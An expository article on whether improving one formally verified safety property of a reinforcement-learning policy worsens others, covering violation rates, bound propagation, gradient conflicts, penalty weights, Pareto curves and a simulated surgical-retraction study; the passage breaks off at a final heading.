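# Whether improving one formally checked safety property degrades others in learned policies

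## How a learned policy is checked and what a violation score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. For a wheeled robot, the observation might be laser distance readings and the direction of the goal, and the action might be a turn or a move forward. Training produces a policy, a function from observations to actions, which is usually a neural network.

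A policy that earns high reward can still behave dangerously in situations that were rare or absent in training. Researchers therefore also write safety properties, which are precise statements of what the policy must never do, and test them by formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every input in a stated set rather than a sample. If a property fails, the designer can alter the reward, train the policy further, or repair it. Each of these changes the policy and may affect properties that held before. Detecting such effects requires measuring those properties before and after the change, so the findings depend on what the checks measure.

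### Reward, return and penalties

The designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each step. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated wheeled robot a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. At every other step, the reward was how much closer the robot had moved to the goal, minus a small constant that favours short paths. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return.

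A penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent does something unwanted, such as hitting a wall. It is a simple way to bring safety into training, but other rewards can outweigh it. If a shortcut through an obstacle adds more reward than the collision penalty subtracts, the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut. Marchesini's group built some simulated obstacles that the robot could pass straight through, so such shortcuts were possible.

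Return and success rate can also stay high while safety gets worse. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) trained navigation policies from five random seeds and tracked the success rate and the share of tested inputs on which the policy respected two safety properties. Around epoch 25,000, when the robot was already reaching its goals reliably, the safe share dropped as the policies learned shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles.

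### Checking the network alone

The first kind of check looks at a single decision. The robot network in the 2023 study has 13 inputs: 11 laser readings, plus the distance and heading of the goal. One property reads, in effect, "if the front laser reading lies between 0 and 0.05, then whatever the other readings and wherever the goal, do not drive forward". The "if" part marks out a box, with one interval for each input. The "then" part compares outputs. The network computes a score for each action and the robot takes the action with the highest score, so the property holds if, everywhere in the box, the score for "forward" stays below the score of some other action. (Where a policy draws its actions at random according to the scores, this covers only the likeliest action.)

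A verifier needs only the network's weights to check such an input-output property. Nobody has to model the robot or the room, an advantage that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also lists for this approach. But the check cannot rule out a collision. The figure of 0.05 comes from the researchers' measurement of the distance the robot needs to turn away at full speed. If that measurement is wrong, or the obstacle is moving, the robot can still crash even when the policy satisfies the property at every input.

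The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Engineers compressed its very large lookup table into a set of neural networks. One of the system's properties requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that satisfying such properties does not prove the system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command and what the system advises a few seconds later. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a rough measure of this gap by comparing networks with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters. A network that met all 15 of the standard ACAS properties still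 had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%.

A violation also does not show that a collision will happen. A box lets the 11 laser readings vary independently, so it includes many combinations that no possible room would produce. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) call errors on such inputs spurious and propose restricting the verifier to inputs that are likely under a model of the data.

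### Passing bounds through the network

How can a computer check infinitely many inputs? One common way is to push whole intervals through the network in place of single numbers. Take an invented network with two inputs. The first, d, is the distance to an obstacle on the left. The second, g, is the direction of the goal, from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left). The property is that for d between 0 and 0.2, and any g, the score for turning left must stay below the score for turning right. The network has two hidden units and two outputs:

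- h₁ = max(0, 2g + d − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, 1 − g)
- left = h₁, right = 2h₂

To find an upper bound on a weighted sum, the verifier uses the largest value of each input with a positive weight and the smallest value of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the opposite. Over the whole box, this puts 2g + d − 1 between −1 and 1.2. The max(0, …) step replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.2. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Using these bounds in the output layer gives a left score between 0 and 1.2 and a right score between 0 and 2. Because the two ranges overlap, they don't show which score is higher, so the verifier cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

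| Range of g | Left score | Right score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 | undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 2 | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.5 | unsafe |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.75 to 1 | safe |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.75 | undecided |

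After three cuts, the verifier has proved 62.5% of the box safe and 25% unsafe, leaving 12.5% undecided. This network is simple enough to solve by hand, and it violates the property exactly where g is at least (3 − d)/4, which is 27.5% of the box. These failures occur because the network turns left when the goal is far to the left, whether or not there is an obstacle.

On real networks the bounds are much looser than this, because the calculation ignores the fact that the units of a layer all depend on the same inputs. In one test by Corsi and colleagues in 2020, Neurify, an established verifier, gave an interval of width 11 for an output that varied by about 0.009 over the whole input region. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. Splitting also never finishes on its own, because the two scores are equal along the border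 between safe and unsafe inputs, and a thin strip around that border stays undecided however finely the verifier cuts. ProVe, the tool Corsi and colleagues introduced in 2021, stops at a minimum piece size, which they set to the precision of their robot's laser sensor.

### Checking the policy together with its surroundings

Closed-loop verification checks for collisions directly. It needs a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states, and a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond to each action. The verifier computes the possible actions the network could take from the starting states, uses the model to compute the possible next states, and repeats the process from there. If none of these states is unsafe, no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the steps covered. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*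 (2025), a report on a verifier contest, gives the example of a controller that has to keep a car at a safe distance over some time horizon.

This is a far stronger result than an input-output property gives, but it holds only for the model. In their study of ACAS Xu, for example, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly. They counted a state as unsafe if the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and as a starting state if they were more than 60,760 feet apart. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states, one second of flight at a time, looking for a path to a starting state. To make this tractable, they rounded the state to a grid before running the networks, so a proof would cover only the rounded system. They could not prove safety for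 the full range of speeds. When they refined the grid, they found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks also end in a collision, even though every assumption favoured the system.

Errors also accumulate across steps. Each step's computed set is slightly too large and the next step starts from it, so after many steps the set may touch an unsafe region that no real trajectory reaches. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this was a serious problem with early tools. A failed closed-loop proof can therefore mean that the policy is dangerous or that the bounds are loose, and a concrete trajectory, like those Bak and Tran found, is needed to tell which.

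Most verification work checks single decisions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call these checks step-wise, and checks over several decisions multi-step. Only three of the methods in their overview table are multi-step, and they found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. The tools for step-wise checks are mature, but the policies in the survey's own comparison are small. They are fully connected networks with a few discrete actions, trained on ACAS Xu, a simulated aircraft task, and two textbook control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander. Verifying policies with memory, teams of agents, and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) remains an open problem.

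### The violation rate

A verdict of "fails" applies both to a policy that nearly always does the wrong thing and to one that errs only in a small, unusual part of the box. The verdict often can't distinguish a policy before a change from the same policy after it, because both versions fail. The violation rate allows a finer comparison. It is the size of the part of the box where the policy breaks the property, divided by the size of the whole box. The invented network above has a rate of 27.5%.

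Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute the exact share of inputs that violate a property. They use an ordinary verifier to check whether each piece of the input region contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. A piece with no violating inputs counts as 0%, and a piece with no satisfying inputs counts as 100%. If a piece contains both, they halve it and check again. On a tiny example network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, they count 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. This computation can be slow for larger networks. Finding a single counterexample is already NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove that counting all counterexamples is #P-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder still.

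In practice, people therefore use approximate methods. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues includes a small aircraft benchmark on which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On the simulated aircraft task, the approximate methods took between 66 and 656 seconds, and the survey lists no exact result. Plain sampling is faster still. On ten networks from different points in training, Marchesini and colleagues found an average violation rate over three properties of 76.5% with ProVe and 76.0% with just 100 sampled inputs per property. ProVe took over two and a half minutes, and sampling took about a twentieth of a second. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect a large change in the violation rate, but it is unreliable when the rate is near zero. If a property fails on one input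 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 misses the failure more than a third of the time.

### Volume is not frequency

The violation rate weights every part of the box by its volume, but a policy in use does not visit all parts equally. Suppose a designer retrains the invented network until it breaks the property only where g is above 0.98, which lowers the violation rate from 27.5% to 2%. Suppose also that the robot works in a building where nearly all the destinations lie hard to the left, so that g is above 0.98 for 90% of the time it spends close to a left-hand obstacle. The robot then makes the wrong decision for that 90% of the time, even though the violation rate is still 2%.

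In general, if no part of the box receives more than c times the visits it would get under an even spread, the chance of a violation at a visited state in the box is at most c times the violation rate. If visits are spread evenly, c is 1 and the chance equals the violation rate. In the invented building, c is at least 45. The violation rate does not measure how often the robot enters the box.

The literature is inconsistent on whether the violation rate is an upper bound on the true probability of a violation. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues wrote that the rate does not measure this probability, since the states in a box are not equally likely, and that it is usually an upper or a lower bound. A year later the same three researchers called it an upper bound, and so did Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, a study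 of simulated surgery. Both 2021 papers support the claim with plots in which the violating states lie away from the states that the policy commonly visits. The CartPole plot covers 10,000 episodes. These plots are decent evidence about those policies in those environments, but they don't show that the rate is an upper bound in general.

Some evidence suggests that the violation rate still tracks danger. In the 2021 ACAS comparison, Corsi and colleagues picked six networks with equally high reward but violation rates ranging from about 50% down to about 5%. The two properties checked were never to turn towards an intruder that is close on the left, and never to turn towards one that is close on the right. The estimated collision rate fell along with the violation rate, from 14.21% to 0.72%. I would be cautious about applying this result to a policy before and after retraining, because retraining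 changes which inputs the policy encounters as well as how it responds to them. A retrained policy can have a lower violation rate and still encounter the inputs on which it fails more often than before.

One remedy is to replace volume with the measure proposed in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), the probability of a violation under a stated distribution of inputs. After retraining a policy, someone would have to run it to estimate that distribution again.

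### One number for many properties

Researchers often average the rates of several properties, or add them up, and this can hide exactly the effect at issue. In one of their environments with moving obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues trained policies with and without a penalty for collisions and then scored three properties with a formal verifier:

| Property | No penalty | Collision penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
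| Obstacle in front: do not go forward | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Obstacle on the left: do not turn left | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Obstacle on the right: do not turn right | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The sum falls by more than half, while the average score for driving at an obstacle straight ahead rises by a third, to 0.32. Chance could easily account for that rise, because the spread across separate training runs is 0.23, nearly three times the size of the rise. Comparing a single pair of policies would have given even weaker evidence.

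Testing whether improving one property degrades another therefore requires scoring every property separately before and after the change, with the same boxes and verifier settings, over several training runs. Task performance should be reported alongside these scores, because a policy can reduce violations by doing less of its task, as when a robot stands still. An increase in a property's violation rate from zero to 0.1% after retraining is easy to miss in an average, but it means that a property previously proved to hold now has a counterexample.

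## Why a gain on one property can cost another

When retraining improves one property and makes another worse, there are three possible explanations. The properties may be incompatible, so that no policy can satisfy both in that environment. They may be compatible with each other but conflict with the task, so that every policy that satisfies both performs the task badly. Or the cause may be training interference, where some policy satisfies both properties but training for one broke the other. The before-and-after scores can be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better training can fix interference, but incompatible properties stay incompatible until someone weakens one of them or changes what the agent can do.

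### A robot in a corridor

Take an invented robot that moves along a corridor. Its position s runs from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, and its action a is its speed, with positive numbers meaning rightwards. The policy is a(s) = ws + b, so training can adjust only w and b. There are two properties:

- A: for s between 0 and 0.4, a must be at least 0 (near the left wall, do not move left).
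- B: for s between 0.6 and 1, a must be at most 0 (near the right wall, do not move right).

With w = −1 and b = 0.3, the robot heads for s = 0.3 from either side. It breaks A between 0.3 and 0.4, which is 25% of A's region, and never breaks B.

A designer who considers only A now trains the policy to remove that 25%. The penalty is the robot's leftward speed, averaged over A's region, and w stays fixed. At b = 0.3 the slope of this penalty with respect to b is −0.25, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 2 takes b to 0.8. A then holds everywhere, so the penalty is zero and training stops. But the robot now moves toward s = 0.8 and breaks B between 0.6 and 0.8, which is 50% of B's region. This was avoidable, because any b from 0.4 to 0.6 satisfies both properties. This is training interference, and the compensatory behaviour that Pore and colleagues report in simulated surgery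 may be another example.

If the regions are wider and overlap, so that A covers 0 to 0.6 and B covers 0.4 to 1, then between 0.4 and 0.6 a must be both at least 0 and at most 0, and the robot must stand still. A straight line that is zero along a stretch is zero everywhere, so the only safe policy of this form has w = 0 and b = 0, and the robot never moves. The properties are still compatible with each other, but they conflict with the task if the robot has to carry something down the corridor. A more flexible network could move the robot outside the overlap, but not across it.

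Finally, if the inequalities are strict, A requires a above 0 and B requires a below 0. No action in the middle stretch satisfies both, so the properties are incompatible however large the network is. The middle stretch makes up a third of each region, and the policy violates at least one property in every state there, so the two violation rates must add up to at least 33.3%. Training can change how these violations are divided between A and B but can't eliminate them. With w = −1, for example, moving b from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers A's rate from 33.3% to 0 and raises B's from 0 to 33.3%.

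In principle, it is easy to check whether properties about single decisions are incompatible, by searching for an input that lies in several boxes at once and has no permitted action. The wheeled-robot rules against driving at an obstacle in front, on the left or on the right could be incompatible in this way. If each box leaves the other laser readings free, and the robot can only go forward, left or right, then it has no permitted action in a dead end with obstacles on all three sides. Adding a "stop" action makes the rules compatible, though the robot may then stay in the dead end forever. Constraints that a repair method imposes on a network can conflict in a similar way.

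Over many steps, whether properties are incompatible can also depend on where the agents start. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, study groups of drones in which every pair must keep a minimum distance. Computing all the states from which two drones can still avoid each other is feasible. With a third drone nearby, a state can pass this test for every pair separately and still leave no way to keep all the pairs apart. Control theorists call such a state a leaky corner, and drones that enter one will break at least one constraint, even though the constraints were compatible a few seconds earlier. Choi and colleagues therefore train the drones to stay out of the range where such conflicts can arise, and add a safety filter, a program that corrects an action just before the drone carries it out.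 Locating the leaky corners without redoing the whole calculation for all the drones together is an open problem. Choi and colleagues also describe gridlock, a milder outcome in which the constraints conflict with the task, so the drones keep apart but stop making progress towards their destinations.

### Why a step that helps one property can harm another

Interference has a simple explanation in terms of gradients. Write θ for the network's weights, and P_A and P_B for the penalties on violating A and B. The gradient ∇P_A lists the slope of P_A with respect to each weight. Gradient descent on P_A replaces θ with θ − η∇P_A, where η is a small step size. The resulting change in the other penalty is approximately

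−η⟨∇P_A, ∇P_B⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. If the inner product is negative, the step that lowers P_A raises P_B.

With the corridor's original regions and inequalities, a policy with w = 1 and b = −0.5 always moves the robot towards the nearer wall. It breaks both properties throughout their regions, and each penalty equals 0.3. The gradients with respect to (w, b) are ∇P_A = (−0.2, −1) and ∇P_B = (0.8, 1), and their inner product is −0.16 − 1 = −1.16. From this policy, a step of size 0.1 against ∇P_A lowers P_A to 0.196 but raises P_B to 0.416. Similarly, a step against ∇P_B raises P_A.

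These two properties are still compatible. Lowering w by 2 for every 1 added to b reduces both penalties at the same rate, and a full step ends at w = −1 and b = 0.5, where the robot heads for the middle of the corridor. A negative inner product therefore means only that, at the current weights, following one property's gradient alone will hurt the other. It is not evidence that the properties are incompatible.

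The inner product can also fail to predict harm. In the earlier example, where b jumped from 0.3 to 0.8, B held with a margin at the start, so its penalty and gradient were both zero, and so was the inner product. The harm came from the size of the step. Penalties that start only when a property fails all have this weakness, because they don't measure how close a satisfied property is to failing.

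### What training methods do about conflicting gradients

Researchers have developed several ways to handle these conflicts when training policies under multiple safety constraints. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls two constraints conflicting if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is below a negative threshold. In the corridor example, the cosine is about −0.89. The paper's example is a car that must stay in its lane and keep above a minimum speed. The paper calls constraints redundant if their gradients point in nearly the same direction, as those for lane-keeping and collision avoidance do in the same scene.

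Yao and colleagues' method, GradS, goes through the constraints in random order and keeps a gradient only if it neither conflicts with nor duplicates one already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random for the update. Applied to the bad corridor policy, GradS would keep A or B and drop the other, whose penalty would then rise on that step. The method is supposed to help over many steps, because random choices help the policy leave places where opposing gradients cancel. Yao and colleagues report better safety and higher reward on simulated robots penalized for colliding or leaving the permitted area, for driving too fast and for driving too slowly. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient over training, but the bound grows with the number of gradients GradS drops. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each constraint improves, or even that none gets worse.

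Projection is a more careful approach. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) use one direction that raises the task return and another that lowers a measure of risk. When the two have a negative inner product, they subtract from each the part that opposes the other, then step along a weighted sum of what remains. They prove that with exact gradients and a small enough step, this both raises the return and lowers the risk. If the directions are almost exactly opposed, little remains after the subtraction, and the method follows the risk direction alone.

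In Hao and colleagues' simulated car task, this method ended with a violation rate of 0.48% and a return of 28.61. The competitor with the highest return, 30.71, had a violation rate of 6.56%. On a race-car task, the method gave up much more return for safety. It had a violation rate of 4.49% and a return of 13.86, compared with 83.55% and 25.86 for the same competitor. These are good results for the conflict between safety and the task, but we can learn little from them about conflicts among safety properties, because Hao and colleagues merge all the constraints into a single risk score before computing any gradient. That score can fall while violations of one constraint increase, much as the sum of three violation rates fell in Marchesini and colleagues' experiment while one of the rates rose.

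*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves the conflict between reward and cost through the actions the agent tries during data collection, without changing the weight updates. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) builds on projection to set priorities among a robot's many reward terms. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) comes closest of the three to guaranteeing that a gain on one property will not break another, because it aims to satisfy every constraint at every training iteration. It still allows a constrained quantity to worsen until it reaches its limit, and the constraints apply to cumulative quantities over a run, not to the policy's decision at every input.

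Most of this work assumes that the constraints are compatible. Yao's group assume that some policy satisfies all of them, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some policy does so with some margin. The method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts only movement towards a constraint. In many practical cases, its central assumption amounts to having no more active constraints than the action has independent components. This assumption fails in the middle of the corridor with overlapping regions, where two constraints are active and the action has one component. These assumptions are reasonable for proving that an algorithm converges, but they mean that the methods address interference without establishing that the properties are compatible, which has to be shown separately.

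### What a heavier penalty guarantees

A common response to a failed property is to increase the weight of its penalty and train again. If training finds the exact optimum both times, we can work out what effect this must have.

Let V be the expected penalised violation of the property in question and λ its weight. Let T be everything else in the objective, that is, the task return minus the other weighted penalties. Training maximises T − λV. Suppose policy 1 is the optimum at weight λ₁ and policy 2 is the optimum at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

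- T₁ − λ₁V₁ ≥ T₂ − λ₁V₂
- T₂ − λ₂V₂ ≥ T₁ − λ₂V₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling T₁ and T₂ gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(V₁ − V₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, V₂ cannot exceed V₁, so the penalised violation cannot rise. The first line rearranges to T₁ − T₂ ≥ λ₁(V₁ − V₂). If λ₁ is not negative, the right-hand side is at least 0, so T cannot improve.

T is a total, and each of its parts can rise or fall. A heavier collision penalty might slow a robot down, reducing both speeding and collisions and lowering only the return. If the return rises, however, the other weighted penalties must together rise by at least as much. If everything improves, the earlier policy was not optimal.

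In the corridor robot example, with the original regions and w = −1, suppose the reward is the robot's average speed to the right along the whole corridor, which is b − 0.5. The penalty is its rightward speed averaged over B's region. For any penalty weight λ above 1, the best b is 0.6 + 0.4/λ.

| Weight λ | Best b | Return | Penalty for B, before weighting | Violation rate of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
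| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.000125 | 2.5% |

The violation rate is exactly 1/λ, so it falls as the weight λ grows but never reaches zero. Near b = 0.6, the penalty is almost flat, while the reward for moving right is just as steep as elsewhere. A verifier would report "fails" at every weight in the table, although b = 0.6 satisfies both properties and its return is only 0.01 lower than that of the last row.

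The penalty and the violation rate both fall in this example, but the violation rate can rise while the penalty falls. This is because the penalty depends on how fast the robot moves the wrong way, whereas the violation rate ignores speed. With w = −1 and b = 0.3, B holds, A's penalty is 0.0125 and A's violation rate is 25%. If the robot instead creeps left everywhere at a speed of 0.01, B still holds and A's penalty is lower, at 0.01, but A's violation rate is 100%.

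In real training the gap is wider. The penalty is an average over the states that the policy happens to visit, and it often counts collisions, whereas the property forbids a particular decision near an obstacle. Hao's group make the related criticism that expected cost doesn't show whether the current state or action is leading towards a later violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that safety at every state requires a constraint at every state, and a continuous environment has infinitely many. Recent methods therefore train a second network to supply a penalty weight for each state, but this introduces approximation errors. Training also rarely finds an exact optimum, so even the inequality for the penalised quantity can fail between two actual runs. The derivation helps predict the training objective, but it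 doesn't determine the verified scores.

### Finding the best levels that any policy can reach

Telling incompatibility from interference requires knowing what the best possible policy could do. Probabilistic model checking can compute this for small systems with a known model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes the method as algorithmically checking formally stated properties against a model of a system that involves chance. For a controlled system, the model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state. Given a policy, tools such as PRISM and Storm compute the probability that a property holds. They can also search for the highest probability that any policy can achieve.

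Multi-objective model checking treats several properties at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with one decision among three actions and two target states. The first action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. A policy may also choose among the actions at random, which gives any weighted average of their probability pairs. Checked separately, the targets can be reached with probabilities of at most 0.6 and 0.8, but no policy achieves both. The Pareto curve consists of the pairs in which neither probability can rise without the other falling. Here it runs from (0.6, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

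Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, build this curve by maximising weighted sums of the objectives. With equal weights, the third action is best in the example, with a total of 1, so no policy can achieve probabilities that add up to more than 1, such as (0.6, 0.5). Weighting target 1 five times as heavily as target 2 rules out (0.55, 0.3), because the best weighted total is 3 and that pair would need 5 × 0.55 + 0.3 = 3.05. Because the achievable pairs form a convex set, every impossible pair can be ruled out by some choice of weights. The curve can have very many corners, but Etessami and colleagues prove that approximating it to any chosen accuracy takes polynomial time in the size of the model.

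The curve also shows how much of a loss was avoidable. Suppose retraining a policy for target 1 changes its scores on targets 1 and 2 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.1). The best score any policy can reach on target 2 while scoring 0.55 on target 1 is 0.25. So 0.25 of the 0.4 lost on target 2 was unavoidable given the gain on target 1, and the other 0.15 was avoidable interference.

This calculation assumes that the policy may act at random. A network that always takes its highest-scoring action can't mix the three actions, so it can exceed 0.5 on target 1 only by taking the first action, which scores 0 on target 2. According to *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), the best trade-offs can require memory as well as randomness. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) therefore treats what policies with neither can achieve as a separate problem. If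 the model checker searches a wider class of policies than the network belongs to, a loss can look like interference even though no network of that kind could have avoided it.

For a single property of the common "reach this" or "avoid this until that" kind, a policy can achieve the best probability without memory or randomness, so the difficulty disappears. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses that probability as the reference for small policy networks whose weights a language model writes directly. In one of six runs with a safety requirement about fuel reserves, the language model edited the weights to bring the network closer to a dataset of optimal actions. Agreement with the dataset rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model got the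 network to meet it again. The requirement was still achievable, so this looks like interference, though it is a single run without gradient training.

The same technique can detect a conflict between safety properties and the task. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that can switch between a learned controller and a simpler, safer one. Always using the safer controller guarantees safety but may severely degrade performance. The paper's method treats safety as a hard requirement and finds the best compromise among the performance goals that meets it. If the best achievable return under all the safety properties is far below the best return without them, the properties conflict with the task, and better training won't eliminate the difference.

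The main obstacle is building the model. A robot with 11 laser readings has no ready-made finite list of states, so someone has to build a simplified version, and the answers, like closed-loop proofs, hold only for that version. The answers are also probabilities of events over whole runs, so they are a poor reference for violation rates, which are measured on single decisions. Without a usable model, a designer can still show that a set of properties is compatible by producing one policy that provably satisfies them all. Failing to find such a policy doesn't prove that the properties are incompatible.

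## Simulated tissue retraction: training on only some of the safety properties

The study of simulated surgery by Pore and colleagues comes closest to testing the question directly. They trained several policies with penalties for violating only some of the safety properties on a list. A verifier then scored each policy on every property on the list, including those left out of its training.

### The task and its eleven limits

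In keyhole surgery on a kidney, a layer of fat can hide the tumour. Tissue retraction means gripping the fat and pulling it aside. Surgeons do this repeatedly to uncover the anatomy underneath, according to the review *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023). With a da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon has to keep switching between robotic arms or coordinate with an assistant, so retraction is an attractive step to automate. The simulated scene contains one da Vinci arm, several organs and a kidney under deformable fat. The simulation assumes that scans taken before the operation show where the organs and the tumour are.

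The policy controls the tip of the arm and observes eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the three coordinates of the tip, the three coordinates of the current target, and the distance between the two. The target is the tumour until the gripper closes on the fat, and then it is the place to which the arm should lift the fat. An action moves the tip half a millimetre forwards or backwards along an axis, or leaves it still.

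The reward rises as the tip gets closer to its target. It lies between −1 and −0.5 before the grasp and between −0.5 and 0 after it. For the penalised policies, the reward drops by a further 1 at any step where the tip leaves a permitted workspace or the arm touches an organ. This is a heavy penalty, equal to the difference between the worst and the best task reward.

The workspace keeps the tip away from hard structures such as the ribs and the spine, but does not account for contact with soft tissue near the tumour. Pore and colleagues turned its boundaries into eleven input-output properties, which in effect forbid the tip from moving outwards at a limit. Five apply while the arm approaches the tumour and cover the low and high limits on x and z and the low limit on y, the vertical axis. The low x limit protects the spine, and there is no high y limit because there is nothing above the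 tip to hit. The other six apply during retraction and cover both limits on all three axes.

### Six policies

All six policies come from the same learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and differ in their penalties or in how long they trained:

- The unpenalised policy had no safety penalties.
- The all-limits policy had penalties for all eleven limits. Like the unpenalised policy, it took about 800 epochs of 2,000 steps to learn the whole task.
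- The half-trained policy is the all-limits policy after 400 epochs.
- The x–y policy had penalties for the three approach limits on x and y.
- The z policy had penalties for the two approach limits on z and the high x limit of the retraction phase.
- The retraction policy had penalties for the other five retraction limits.

The table gives each policy's violation rate, which is the percentage of a property's input region where the policy violates that property. A dagger marks the limits that a subset policy trained on. The table omits the low y limit of the approach phase and the high z limit of the retraction phase because all six policies have a 0% violation rate on both.

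| Limit | Unpenalised | All limits | Half-trained | x–y | z | Retraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach, x low (spine) | 91.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 0.0† | 14.0 | 86.7 |
| Approach, x high | 7.6 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0† | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, z low | 61.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3† | 40.0 |
| Approach, z high | 29.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0† | 32.3 |
| Retraction, x low | 11.3 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6† |
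| Retraction, x high | 20.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 |
| Retraction, y low | 75.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Retraction, y high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Retraction, z low | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0† |
| Average of all eleven | 27.02 | 3.07 | 39.31 | 14.52 | 19.65 | 15.24 |

Penalizing violations of every limit lowered the average from 27.02% to 3.07%, and the all-limits policy satisfies nine of the eleven properties at every input in their regions. The averages for the three subset policies fall between those two figures, but they mix the limits each policy was trained on with the limits it wasn't.

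The half-trained policy has the worst average of all, 39.31%, which is unusual for an early stage of training. In their 2020 experiments, Corsi and colleagues found that policies scored as very safe at first because the agents stayed still or hardly left their starting positions. The surgical policy at epoch 400 was past that stage. It had largely learned to approach the tumour, but the big rise in reward that came with learning to retract safely happened 400 epochs later. The comparison with the unpenalised policy is also uneven, because that policy had finished training.

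The half-trained and all-limits policies are the study's only before-and-after pair, because they are the same policy at two points in training. Between those points, eight violation rates fell, two stayed at zero, and the rate for the approach phase's low z limit rose from 0 to 9.4%. Halfway through training, the policy respected that limit at every input in the region. After 400 more epochs, it violated the limit at some inputs, even though training still penalized crossing it.

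### Counting the effect on omitted limits

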